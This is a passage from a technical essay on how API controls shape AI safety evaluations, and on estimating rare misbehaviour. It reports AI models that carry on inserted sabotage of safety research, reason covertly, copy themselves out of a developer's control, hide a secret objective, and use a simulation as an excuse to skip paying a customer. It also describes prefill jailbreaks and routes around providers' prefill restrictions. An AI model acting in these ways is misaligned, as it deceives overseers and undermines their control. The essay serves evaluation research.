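Of these controls, prefill seems the most likely to have been restricted because of jailbreaks, given how well it works in them. Yet neither Google's guide nor Anthropic's notice about Haiku 5.5 gives a reason for rejecting prefilled turns. Another possible explanation is that reasoning models write their reasoning before the reply, and prefill disrupts that order by supplying the start of the reply first. Google directs developers who relied on prefill to system instructions and structured outputs, which cover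 many of its ordinary uses.

A provider's removal of prefill is poor evidence that it found that particular model vulnerable, or that the model would behave badly after a prefill. The removal does mean that ordinary customers can't send prefilled requests through that API, which is what matters for the deployment envelope.

### Routes that remain

Full-turn prefill is the largest gap in these restrictions. Google rejects a request only if the last non-empty turn belongs to the model, so a caller can still invent a model turn and put a user message after it. Anthropic's ban also covers only partial-turn prefill, and OpenAI accepts earlier assistant messages as part of its normal format. A tester who drops all prefill because a provider has "removed prefill" would leave out something that every customer can still do.

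Providers have also started to restrict this method. Gemini attaches a thought signature, a piece of encoded data, to parts of its output, and callers have to send it back in later requests. For Gemini 3 Pro and later models, Google Cloud returns an error if a required signature is missing. An invented turn has no real signature, so some invented histories will fail, particularly those that show the model calling a tool. Anthropic's check on thinking blocks has a similar effect on edited histories. Neither measure stops a caller from inventing a plain text exchange.

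Structured outputs still allow a narrower form of partial-turn prefill. A schema can restrict a field to a single permitted value, and if that field comes first, the developer has in effect written the first words of a reply that the model must continue. However, the model may treat words inside a data field differently from the start of a sentence, and providers limit which kinds of schema they accept. Testers would have to measure whether this method produces misbehavior as readily as ordinary prefill, but they shouldn't assume that it stopped working when providers removed prefill.

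Some older models still offer these controls. Claude Haiku 4.5 accepts prefill, as does Opus 4.5, which was still on Anthropic's list of models in October 2026. Anthropic scheduled Claude Sonnet 4.5 for retirement on November 30. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which are not reasoning models and accept both logit bias and log-probabilities, on January 14, 2027. Until these models are retired, products built on them can be run with a wider range of settings than products built on their successors.

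Access to older models can also depend on an evaluator's account history. Since September 18, Google has limited the Gemini 2.5 models to people who had actively used them before, so an evaluator who opens an account today can't get log-probabilities from Gemini 2.5 Flash, though an established customer still can. At Anthropic, account age can determine whether sending an edited conversation to Opus 5.5 returns an error.

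Some models are never generally available. Only organizations that Anthropic has verified can use Claude Mythos 5.2. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) describe variants of Gemini 4 for defensive cybersecurity that are open only to customers Google has approved. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4.1 in August, but researchers can apply to keep using it, and evaluators sometimes get special access to current models too. The developer's staff can run a model with any control they like, even one the public API doesn't accept. Anyone who calls a control "unavailable" should therefore specify to whom, since an AI company's staff may be the people using the model for its most sensitive work.

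### When a setting is accepted and ignored

It is worse for an API to ignore a setting than to reject the request, because the tester sees a normal reply with no error and records the result as if the setting had been applied.

Suppose that at a temperature of 1, a model starts its reply with a harmless token 80% of the time and with another token 20% of the time, and it misbehaves whenever it starts with the second. At a temperature of 0, the software always picks the harmless token, so the model never misbehaves. A tester compares this model with an exact copy on another provider's API and sets the temperature to 0 for both. The first API applies the setting, but the second ignores it and samples at 1. The tester measures misbehavior rates of 0% and about 20%, and concludes that the models have very different propensities, even though they are identical.

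The error can also hide a risk. A tester who believes the temperature is zero may run each scenario only once, expecting every run to give the same answer. If the API actually samples at a temperature of 1, a model that misbehaves in 10% of runs will pass a single run 90% of the time. With 20 runs, the tester would have about an 88% chance of seeing the problem at least once. Another tester might try three temperatures, find the same rate of misbehavior each time, and report that the behavior doesn't depend on temperature, even though the API used the same temperature for all three sets of runs.

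Whether a setting works can depend on the route to the model as well as the model itself. Anthropic's API rejects a custom temperature for Claude Opus 4.7. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, accepts the same request, silently drops the setting and returns a reply. Software on the tester's own computer can also affect the result. Older versions of LiteLLM, a toolkit that translates requests between providers' formats, passed a temperature on to GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI rejected the request. LiteLLM's developers have since written a fix that changes how it handles such settings for GPT-6, so the same test script may fail or run depending on which version is installed.

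An API can change the model as well as the settings without returning an error. On October 8, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.5 Flash to Gemini 3.6 Flash. A tester who repeats an old experiment under the old name now tests a different model, which ignores temperature. Google Cloud still lists Gemini 3.5 Flash as a separate model, so the same name may refer to different models on Google's two platforms.

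Reasoning can go missing in the same way. On Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, a thinking block works only for the account that produced it or a linked one. If an outside evaluator replays a conversation that the developer recorded, the API drops the reasoning and answers anyway. It does the same when a conversation moves from Fable 5.2 to another Claude model. An evaluator comparing how two models continue the same conversation would then be giving one of them the conversation without the reasoning.

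A few trial requests can catch most of these problems. To check temperature, the tester can set it to zero and ask the model 20 times to name a random animal. Widely varying answers mean that the setting had no effect. Occasional differences don't prove much, because the servers' arithmetic isn't perfectly repeatable. To check logit bias, the tester can ban a word that the model would otherwise almost certainly use and see whether it still appears. To check log-probabilities, the tester has to look at the values themselves, because the field can be present but empty, as it is in Microsoft's sample reply from GPT-5 on its Azure cloud platform.

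## What does misbehavior after a prefill show about a model?

A tester who inserts part of the model's side of a conversation and then counts misbehavior does not get the rate for ordinary use. Let x be a request, including the system prompt and tools, and let M be the event that the model misbehaves. The default rate is the misbehavior rate when the caller uses no low-level control:

default rate = P(M | x)

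Prefill susceptibility is the misbehavior rate after someone else has written part of the model's side of the conversation. If b is that inserted beginning:

prefill susceptibility = P(M | x, b)

For a run to count toward the default rate, the model has to start misbehaving by itself, whereas a prefill does the starting for it. A sum over every beginning the model could write connects the two rates:

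P(M | x) = Σ_b P(b | x) × P(M | x, b)

Here P(b | x) is the probability that the model writes the beginning b without help. A prefill test estimates P(M | x, b) for the beginnings the tester chose, but not P(b | x). If a model would write a certain beginning only once in a billion runs, misbehaving every time after it would add almost nothing to the default rate of misbehavior. In the jailbreak studies, models that normally refused harmful requests complied with most of them once a prefill had supplied the opening words.

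### The UK institute's continuation test

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has studied both whether a model starts misbehaving and whether it continues misbehavior already under way. Its results appear in Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model with the same weights. Mythos 5 lacks some of Fable 5's safeguards and is open only to approved organizations. The institute tested whether the model would compromise AI safety research while working as a research agent inside an AI company.

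In the unprompted test, the model gets a research task and has to start any sabotage itself. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk et al., 2026) describes an earlier version. The researchers gave each model a programming agent's tools and a task such as producing training data to reduce self-preservation in a model. They varied the goal and method of the research, whether the model being changed was the tested model itself, and whether a user was present. Another model simulated the user and the tools' output. They found no sabotage by Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 or a preview of Claude Opus 4.5. An automated grader flagged some runs, but every one the researchers checked by hand was a false alarm. They warn that a model might sabotage research only when it is confident it won't be caught, or only after some trigger.

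Mythos 5 didn't compromise research in the unprompted test either. The institute then ran a continuation test, which places a model partway through a misaligned course of action and records whether it carries on. The model received a synthetic record of an agent's earlier actions, in which the agent was already compromising the research. Anthropic's card does not describe how the institute produced these records. The institute repeated the test in July for the system card of Claude Opus 5:

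| Model | Carried on, June 2026 | Carried on, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 14% | 13.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2% | 1.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1% | 0.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1% | 0.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Not tested | 0.1% |

The Opus 5 figure comes from 2 cases in 1,482 samples, according to Anthropic's card for that model. If the samples were independent, the true rate is probably between 0.02% and 0.5%, so the gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 is far too large to be chance. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reported that Anthropic didn't give the institute early access to Mythos 5.1, so there is no matching pre-release result for that model.

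The institute also compared each model's reasoning with its output, treating a mismatch as covert behavior. In June it counted only runs in which the model continued the misbehavior and the inserted record included reasoning. It found mismatches in 69% of these runs for Mythos 5, 68% for Mythos Preview, 15% for Opus 4.7 and none for Opus 4.8. The two Opus figures probably rest on very few runs. If the institute used about 1,500 samples per model, a continuation rate of 0.8% gives 12 runs, and zero mismatches in 12 runs could occur with a true rate as high as 22%.

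The July mismatch figures are much lower, at 15.6% for Mythos 5, 1.6% for Opus 5 and between 2.7% and 5.4% for the others. They must cover a wider set of runs, because Opus 5 carried on only twice, and a rate over two runs can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. The two sets of figures therefore don't show that covert behavior fell between June and July.

### Why the result might matter

The institute gives three reasons to take a high continuation rate seriously. First, if a model slips into misaligned behavior during real use, a tendency to continue will keep it misaligned for longer. It might slip, for example, because the user's intentions were unclear at first, small violations grew into larger ones, or something in the context changed the model's persona. Second, a misaligned copy of a model could use prefill to spread its behavior to other copies, much as attackers use prefill in jailbreaks.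 Third, a model that continues sabotage may be more likely to start something similar in another setting, though the institute considers it unclear whether this link exists.

The results so far do little to settle whether models that continue misbehavior more often also start it more often. Mythos 5 continued prefilled misbehavior about 100 times as often as Opus 5, yet neither model compromised research in the unprompted test. Start rates may not follow continuation rates, or they may follow them but be too low in both models for the test to detect.

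A model can also receive a conversation history it didn't write during ordinary product use, without anyone intending an attack. In Anthropic's apps, when a request to Fable 5 triggers one of its safety filters, an Opus model answers instead, presumably with Fable 5's earlier turns still in the conversation.

The institute cautions that models may never encounter histories like these in deployment, and that the scenarios cover only the sabotage of safety research. Every model it tested could also distinguish the tests from real deployment data when asked.

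Secondary accounts can easily omit the condition under which a result was measured. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes Mythos 5 as about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. That matches the ratio of 14% to 2%, but this ratio applies only to runs in which someone had already inserted the sabotage. In the unprompted test, Mythos 5 never compromised the research.

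### From a continuation rate to a frequency

To turn a continuation rate into a frequency, a tester needs a start rate. Let s be the probability that a model starts to compromise research in an ordinary run, and let c be the probability that it carries on after starting. The frequency of sustained sabotage is then:

f = s × c

Take a hypothetical start rate of 1 in 100,000, or 10 starts per million runs. If the model carries on 14% of the time, there are 1.4 cases of sustained sabotage per million runs. If it carries on 1% of the time, there is 0.1. The table shows how much this depends on the start rate:

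| Start rate | Cases per million runs if c = 14% | Cases per million runs if c = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 14 | 1 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.4 | 0.1 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.14 | 0.01 |

A model that continues sabotage 14% of the time but starts it once in a million runs causes less sustained sabotage than one that continues it 1% of the time but starts it once in 10,000 runs. Models may therefore rank differently in a continuation test than in real use.

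Unprompted tests put only a loose limit on s. If a model completes 1,500 runs without sabotage, the tester can be 95% confident that it starts sabotage in fewer than about 2,000 runs per million, which is 200 times the start rate in the example. This uncertainty is much larger than the 14-fold difference between continuation rates of 1% and 14%.

The continuation rate is also irrelevant to some harms. If the first act causes the harm, such as deleting the only copy of a dataset, the relevant frequency is s, which is 10 per million in the example whether or not the model continues.

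### Why inserted beginnings may differ from the model's own

Multiplying s by c assumes that the continuation rate measured after inserted beginnings also holds after beginnings the model writes itself. A model that starts sabotaging research on its own does so in a particular situation, often after reasoning that led it to sabotage. If a person or another model writes the beginning, they choose the situation and how blatant the sabotage is, and may leave out whatever would have led the tested model to sabotage.

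Even perfectly realistic text could give the wrong answer, because the situations that make a model start may also make it carry on. Both s and c vary between situations, and the frequency depends on their average product:

E[s × c] = E[s] × E[c] + Cov(s, c)

E is the average over situations, and the covariance, Cov(s, c), is positive if the two rates tend to be high together. For example, imagine that a model only ever starts to misbehave in 1 situation in 1,000. In those situations, it starts 1% of the time and then continues 60% of the time. In all others, it would continue from an inserted beginning 1% of the time. Its average start rate is again 1 in 100,000.

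A tester who inserts beginnings into randomly chosen situations would measure a continuation rate of about 1.06%. Multiplying that by the average rate of real starts gives about 0.1 cases per million runs. The true frequency is 6 per million, more than 50 times as high, because every real start happens in the tempting situation.

Anthropic has seen a related effect in tests of destructive behavior. The company took internal sessions of Claude Code, its programming agent, in which a model had acted destructively without permission, such as by deleting files or changing a live database. It cut each session off just before the destructive act and let several models continue for up to eight actions. In earlier experiments of this kind, models were more likely to act destructively when they continued sessions they had produced themselves. Anthropic calls this a selection effect, because a session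 is included only if its original model acted destructively at that point, and the same model is likely to do so again.

Anthropic collected sessions from several models and averaged the results to make the comparison between models fair. Predicting how often one model misbehaves in use, however, requires the beginnings of that model's own sessions, sampled as often as they occur in use, including the many that never lead to misbehavior.

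A prefill can also raise the rate of misbehavior. It may put the model in a position it would never have reached on its own, and a long misaligned history gives it a pattern to continue. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier Anthropic test in which Claude Opus 4 generally kept copying itself out of the company's control once it believed it had started. Anthropic attributed this to the model deferring too much to its user, which in these cases was a past instance of itself. If that is right, a model can continue an attempt it has little tendency to start.

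### Can a model tell that someone else wrote its words?

A continuation test works best if the model treats the inserted history as its own. Prefill awareness is a model's ability to tell that someone inserted or edited text attributed to it. In their June 2026 study of this ability, Wang and colleagues used trivial questions because a model that abandons a harmful prefill may just be refusing the content. GPT-5 wrote the questions, and 1,527 remained after deduplication. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 652 of these consistently enough to use.

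For each of their three kinds of insertion, the researchers counted resistance when the model's final answer departed from the inserted position. They counted detection when the model, asked afterwards, answered that some of the earlier text was not its own. The results for Opus 4.5 were:

| Inserted text | Detected | Detected but followed | Resisted but not detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the reasoning | 34% | 11% | 25% |
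| Start of the reply | 35% | 28% | 12% |
| Complete earlier answer | 9% | 4% | 28% |

Opus 4.5 never denied writing text that it had written. Its total resistance was highest for inserted reasoning, at 48.6%. Detection and resistance often didn't occur together, so a tester can't use one to measure the other.

Detection and resistance also depend on different factors. When another model rephrased the inserted text, the odds that Opus 4.5 detected it rose almost fivefold, but there was no consistent effect on resistance. The odds of resistance were about 32 times higher when the text argued against the model's usual preference. Testers usually have a different model write their prefills, which may make the prefills easier to detect.

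The detection rates depend heavily on how the researchers asked. Their standard question demanded an immediate answer. With the most effective version they tried, detection of inserted reasoning reached 95%, partly because of how the reasoning was inserted. For closed models that don't accept a prefill in their real reasoning, the researchers put a visible reasoning tag at the start of the reply. Opus 4.5 rarely writes such a tag when it answers a casual question. When it detected inserted reasoning, 97% of its explanations cited an odd structure, nearly always the tag.

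In a further experiment, which used questions about ethics and about behavior such as seeking power, resistance to inserted reasoning rose from 49% to 87%. Balanced accuracy, the average of the model's success rates on inserted text and on its own text, fell from 67% to 53%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When Opus 4.5 objected, it treated the inserted text as its own mistake or complained that the question was loaded. So a model can reject a bad beginning without recognizing that someone else wrote it, and a low continuation rate isn't necessarily due to prefill awareness.

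### The 88% figure

Wang and colleagues also built their own continuation test from 500 transcripts, written mostly by Gemini 2.5 Pro, in which AI agents do something seriously misaligned, such as stealing model weights or sabotaging research. They cut each transcript just before a misaligned message in its last quarter and had the tested model write one response. GPT-5.2 avoided continuing the misbehavior about 94% of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5 about 92%, compared with 76% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 58% for the much older Claude 3 Haiku.

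The researchers then asked each model whether it had generated the earlier messages or whether someone had inserted them. Opus 4.5 denied writing them in 88% of the transcripts. This doesn't establish strong prefill awareness, because the experiment has no control and a model that denied every bad act would score 100%. A control would need transcripts in which Opus 4.5 had actually misbehaved this badly, and researchers have trouble getting a model to produce those. Without them, nobody knows how often Opus 4.5 would also deny serious misbehavior of its own.

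This is a realistic worry. On ordinary programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 disowned nearly everything, including most of its own successful work. The question also mentioned prefill attacks, a hint the model wouldn't get in a real deployment. In a separate experiment where a turn in the conversation had been replaced, models that only had to continue the conversation almost never remarked on the change, and only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever did.

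Some of the apparent awareness came from a software fault in Inspect, the institute's open-source testing framework, which the researchers used. When Inspect reloaded saved GPT-5.2 conversations for some other models, it added a tag full of encoded data to the assistant's messages. Inspect's viewer didn't show the tag, but it was in the tested model's input, and Opus 4.5 sometimes cited it as evidence that it hadn't written the text. Removing the tags cut Opus 4.5's attribution rate on chat transcripts from 34% to 10%, though the rate on programming tasks rose from 43% to 51%. Testers can catch this kind of problem by reading the raw API requests.

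Testers can also make the inserted text more natural. When Wang and colleagues had Opus 4.5 write the insertions itself, imitating five of its normal answers, detection fell to 6% for reasoning and to zero for the other two kinds. Resistance also fell, but by less. This method removes differences in style, but the model still might not have written that beginning on its own.

### How awareness can bias the measured rate

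Suppose a model recognizes the inserted history in a fraction d of the runs and always behaves well when it does. In the remaining runs, it carries on at its true rate c. The tester measures:

m = (1 − d) × c

Suppose the measured rate m is 2%. The model's true rate is about 3% if it recognizes 35% of the histories, and about 17% if it recognizes 88%. At 88%, the tester would report a rate roughly eight times too low for the case that matters, in which the model itself has begun to misbehave and has no foreign text to notice.

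This is an extreme case, because recognition doesn't always lead to good behavior. Opus 4.5 often followed an inserted preference that it later identified as foreign. Awareness of being in a test could even raise the rate of misbehavior. Anthropic's June card includes results from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in simulated businesses. Fable 5 sometimes used the simulation as an excuse, and at one point reasoned that it could skip paying a customer because the customers weren't real. A tester therefore can't use the 88% from one study to correct a rate from another.

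Awareness could also distort comparisons between models, though it doesn't seem to explain the institute's results by itself. In July, the institute asked models to tell real deployment records from synthetic copies. Opus 5 was right 95% of the time, Mythos 5 88%, Opus 4.8 86% and Mythos Preview 84%, according to Anthropic. Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 were about equally good at this, yet Mythos 5 continued sabotage 17 times as often. This is only indirect evidence, because recognizing a test is a different skill from recognizing inserted turns.

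A model can score well on a prefill test even when it has a secret objective. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) gave GPT-4.1 a hidden objective, such as getting a user's email address, and told it to keep the objective confidential. They then inserted an earlier turn in which the model admitted to having a secret objective, and questioned it further. Across four tasks, they recovered none of the details, with or without the prefill. After they trained the model to admit factual mistakes, similar questioning recovered between 28% and 100% of the details. The model had a hidden objective both before and after this training, so its earlier good score shows that the full-turn prefill was a poor way to expose the objective.

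### Using a continuation rate in a red line

If a red line limits how often a model may misbehave and counts only ordinary sessions, a continuation test can't show whether the model is within the limit, because the test doesn't measure how often the model starts misbehaving without a prefill. The result can still affect how much unprompted testing a developer needs.

A developer might set a red line of one case of sustained sabotage per million runs. A model that continues sabotage 1% of the time once it has started stays below that line if it starts in fewer than 100 runs per million. To show this with 95% confidence, the developer needs about 30,000 runs without a prefill and no sabotage in any of them. If the model continues 14% of the time, it must start in fewer than about 7 runs per million, and the developer needs about 420,000 such runs. Both run counts assume that the model continues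 sabotage it starts itself as often as sabotage started by a prefill. Without that assumption, the developer can count every start as sustained sabotage, but then needs 3 million such runs.

The continuation rate is direct evidence when the red line covers sessions with inserted histories, for example because customers can send them or because one model takes over another's conversation. A developer might require a continuation rate below 1% on a specified set of histories. Opus 5, which continued in 2 of 1,482 samples, would meet that limit on the institute's set, and Mythos 5 would clearly fail it. The result would apply only to histories like those in the set, and prefill awareness could still make the rate misleadingly low.

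If a developer has a red line that allows no exceptions, such as a rule that a model must never sabotage safety research, it has to decide in advance whether continuing sabotage inserted by a prefill counts as crossing it. If it does, Mythos 5 has crossed the line about 200 times per 1,500 test runs, and Opus 5 has crossed it twice. If it doesn't, neither model has crossed the line in the institute's tests, but a jump from 2% to 14% between models would still be a good reason to run many more unprompted tests in similar situations.

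## What can testers learn from log-probabilities and logit bias?

A tester who can only count misbehavior may need millions of runs to show that it happens less than once in a million. Log-probabilities can reduce that number because they show how likely a model was to write something it didn't write. Requesting them doesn't change the reply, so a rate measured while reading them is still the default rate. Logit bias changes the behavior under test, so a rate measured with it applies to a different configuration unless the tester corrects for the bias.

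### What sampling can't reach

If a model misbehaves with probability p in each run, the chance of seeing no misbehavior in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−np). That chance falls to 5% when np is about 3. After n runs without misbehavior, a tester can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. This is called the rule of three, and for 3,000 runs it gives a limit of 0.1%.

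Log-probabilities can measure much rarer events. Suppose the tester has a particular bad reply in mind, and the natural log-probabilities of its tokens add up to -12. The reply's probability is e⁻¹², or about 6 in a million, so the tester would need about 490,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Computing its probability takes one pass through the model, because the software can feed in the whole reply and score each token given the ones before it.

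The log-probability of a chosen reply gives a lower bound on the rate of misbehavior, and repeated runs give an upper bound. The chosen reply is only one way to misbehave, so the model misbehaves on this request at least 6 times per million runs. If 3,000 runs of the same request produced no misbehavior, the rate is probably at most 1,000 per million. A log-probability can therefore show that a model has crossed a red line, but not that it has stayed within one.

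### What the probability of one reply leaves out

A behavior can be much more probable than any single wording of it. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models reproduce text from their training data. Given the start of a passage from *The Great Gatsby*, Llama 1 13B continued with the exact original text 14.3% of the time. Also counting two nearly identical continuations raised the total to 35.8%. For some passages, the exact text had a probability of zero, while close variants had a combined probability above 85%.

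Memorized text is an easy case because few wordings count as a match, whereas a model can use thousands of different wordings to announce that it is turning off a monitoring system. Long replies also have tiny probabilities, even when they are typical of the model. A 200-token reply with an average log-probability of -0.5 per token has a total log-probability of -100, which is a probability of about 4 in 10⁴⁴. The method therefore works best for short outputs, such as a multiple-choice answer or the name of a tool.

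To account for the many possible wordings, Cooper and colleagues search for the most probable continuations and add up the probabilities of those that match. This gives a guaranteed lower bound on the total probability and takes about as much computation as 20 samples, whereas reliably estimating a 0.1% probability by sampling could take around 100,000 samples. In one example, the lower bound was 89% of the probability estimated from 10,000 samples. The method depends on a few continuations being very likely, so it would probably miss much of the probability of a behavior that the model expresses in many unlikely ways.

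An API also might not let testers score a reply they choose. With OpenAI's API, if the first token of the bad reply isn't among the 20 most likely, the tester knows only that it is no more likely than the least likely of those 20. To read the second token's probability, the tester must make the model continue from the first token, which requires a prefill.

The probabilities also have to match the sampling settings people use. A temperature of 0.5 squares the odds between two tokens, so a token with a 2% chance against a single alternative falls to 0.04%. In the *Gatsby* example, the exact text appears in about one in seven replies when the model samples from its 40 most likely tokens. At a temperature of zero it never appears, because at some point the most likely token differs from the next one in the text. Testers need to know whether an API calculates log-probabilities before or after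 it applies these settings.

Reasoning models raise a harder problem. The log-probability of a reply y depends on the reasoning r that came before it, so the tester has to average over all the reasoning the model might produce for request x:

P(y | x) = Σᵣ P(r | x) × P(y | x, r)

Suppose the bad reply has a probability of 1 in a million after ordinary reasoning, but in 1 of every 1,000 runs the model's reasoning favors that reply and raises its probability to 90%. The overall probability is then about 0.09%, roughly 900 times what the tester would calculate from the log-probabilities after an ordinary run. The tester would need about 3,000 samples of reasoning for a 95% chance of finding one of these rare runs, so using log-probabilities loses most of its advantage over counting bad replies.

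### Forecasting rare behavior

A developer who has tested only a thousand requests also needs to know how bad the worst of a million will be. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses log-probabilities to extrapolate from the smaller number to the larger. It defines a request's elicitation probability as the chance that the request produces an unwanted behavior, and finds that the highest elicitation probability grows in a regular way as the number of requests increases.

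Their method converts each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

It then fits a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of how rare each one is, and extends the line to larger numbers of requests. In effect, each tenfold increase in requests shrinks the logarithm of the highest probability by the same factor. If the worst of 100 requests has a probability of 10⁻⁸ and the worst of 1,000 has 10⁻⁶, the logarithm shrinks by a quarter, from −8 to −6. The forecast for 10,000 requests is then 10⁻⁴·⁵, and for 100,000 it is about 10⁻³·⁴, or 1 in 2,400.

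Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For most tests, they scored one specific harmful answer or a keyword within it. They forecast the worst of up to 90,000 requests from samples of 100 to 1,000, using two Claude models from 2024 and their base versions:

- The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. For forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000, the figure was 86%.
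- The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50, which suggests that some of the misses were very large. A simpler statistical model had an average error of 2.4.
- The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler model.

Jones and colleagues also forecast how many requests would push the keyword's probability above a threshold, with an average error of about 0.8 orders of magnitude. But that probability is calculated as if the model had already written the preceding words of the harmful answer, and they note that an attacker would need prefill to exploit this. The forecasts are therefore closer to estimates of prefill susceptibility than of the default rate.

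A second set of experiments is closer to a propensity test. The researchers generated 100,000 system prompts that gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different jobs and personalities, then asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. A single token shows the model's choice, so alternative wordings are not a problem. The forecast of the highest probability of a misaligned answer was off by 5 percentage points on average, and by 14 points when no system prompt in the test sample had made the misaligned answer the more likely one.

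The researchers acknowledge that a model's answer to a multiple-choice question may not predict what it does with real tools. They also assumed that future requests resemble the ones tested, and never checked a forecast for a deployment more than 1,000 times larger than the test. To check that their results didn't depend on one wording, they ran a smaller experiment that sampled full replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched for the keyword anywhere in them. The average error was only 0.17 powers of ten, but the tests covered just 10,000 requests in total, and some requests needed hundreds of samples.

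### Making rare behavior easier to sample

Later work avoids choosing one wording in advance. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, criticize the hand-picked outputs in Jones and colleagues' forecasts and estimate how often a model gives any harmful reply to a fixed request. They first showed why one reply per request isn't enough. They sent 313 harmful requests, without jailbreaks, to five small open-weight models. The table shows the share of requests that produced a harmful reply:

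| Model | One reply, always using the likeliest token | At least one of 10,000 sampled replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Sampling 10,000 replies to every request is expensive, so the researchers used importance sampling. They made an unsafe version of each model by changing its internal activations, sampled replies from that version, and gave each reply a weight to correct for the change:

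estimated rate = (1/k) Σ h(y) × p(y) / q(y)

Here k is the number of replies, h(y) is 1 if reply y is harmful and 0 otherwise, p(y) is the reply's probability under the original model, and q(y) is its probability under the unsafe model. If the unsafe model is 100 times as likely as the original to write a harmful reply, that reply counts as one hundredth of a case. The tester needs log-probabilities to calculate these weights.

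The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The method also worked for flattery and making up facts, which are propensities in the usual sense. Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewordings of a request could change its risk by several powers of ten, so even a precise estimate for one request is weak evidence about a whole deployment.

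*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of much rarer events by training a modified copy of the model to produce them. The paper tests more than 300 events with probabilities down to 1 in a billion. Among the events that were easiest to verify, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling for those rarer than 1 in 10 million, even counting the training. On GPT-2, estimates from 128 samples were within 1.2 powers of ten of the true probability 95% of the time, on average across these events. These were artificial events with known probabilities, such as the appearance of particular tokens, in models with at most 2.6 billion parameters. Nobody has shown comparable accuracy for sabotage by a frontier model.

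Other studies vary the request instead of the reply. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) looked for inputs that make a chosen token the model's top choice. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes the chance that a random input triggers one token from the chance that a fixed request leads to a harmful reply. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) concentrated its tests on inputs likely to cause mistakes, and estimated error rates of 0.01% to 0.1% with a relative standard error of about 1%. A tester who reports a rare-event probability has to specify whether it averages over requests, replies or both.

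### Non-public access at the UK institute

Testers can also use log-probabilities to improve their tests. The UK AI Security Institute used new methods to make its simulated environments more realistic when it tested Mythos 5 for Anthropic's June 2026 system card. The institute disclosed that these methods relied on non-public API access to the probabilities the model assigned to certain tokens. It also had access to the model's full reasoning.

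The card attributes the methods to forthcoming research with Anthropic and others. That research is probably *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which came out in September and includes authors from both organizations. Ahlqvist and colleagues used Petri, an open-source tool in which an auditor model plays the user and simulates the results of the tested model's actions.

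In one version of the method, the auditor drafts its next action, and a second copy of the tested model answers with a single letter to indicate whether the conversation comes from a test or from real use. The software reads the log-probabilities of both letters, gets suggestions from the judging copy, and repeats the process. It then continues with the draft that seemed most like real use. Log-probabilities help because the judge might answer "test" 98% of the time for one draft and 94% for another, a difference that would take hundreds of sampled answers to detect.

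The researchers had another model grade how strongly Sonnet 4.6 voiced suspicion that it was in a test. After 11 rounds of revision, the average suspicion score fell from 13% to 2% of the maximum. When shown pairs of transcripts, one from a test and one from real use, Sonnet 4.6 picked the test transcript as more realistic in 35% of pairs, up from 12%. Random guessing would give 50%. Its score for concerning behavior rose from 10% to 18%, so less realistic tests may have understated its tendency to misbehave.

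Mythos 5 never mentioned the possibility of a test in the institute's unprompted evaluation, and mentioned it in only 1.3% of continuation runs. But when asked to distinguish real deployment records from synthetic copies, it was right 84% of the time, and the new methods barely reduced this ability. Souly and colleagues note that some awareness of being tested may be unavoidable, because models rarely get such high-stakes tasks in ordinary use.

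Ahlqvist and colleagues also found that realism testing doesn't require log-probabilities. Four rounds of revision on Sonnet 4.6 raised the share of pairs in which the test looked more realistic from 12% to 29% with log-probabilities, to 30% when the judge compared two drafts directly, and to 37% when the judge wrote down its own probability estimate. The comparison used only 50 scenarios, so it doesn't establish which method is best, but outside testers now have a workable substitute for log-probabilities in realism testing.

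### What outside testers lose

Testers without log-probabilities have no equally good way to measure rare replies. Most of the researchers who made the 2025 forecasts worked at Anthropic, whose public API doesn't offer log-probabilities. Angell et al. and Yang et al. use methods that need even more access, because they change a model's activations or weights. Outsiders can repeat this work on open-weight models but not on the strongest closed ones.

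*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often models produce extremely long replies to prompts from an artificial distribution, using only the replies and no log-probabilities. The method sends 1,000 prompts, keeps the 10% with the longest replies, and generates 900 variants that are at least as extreme. It repeats this until enough replies pass the target length. Each round reaches events about ten times rarer than the last.

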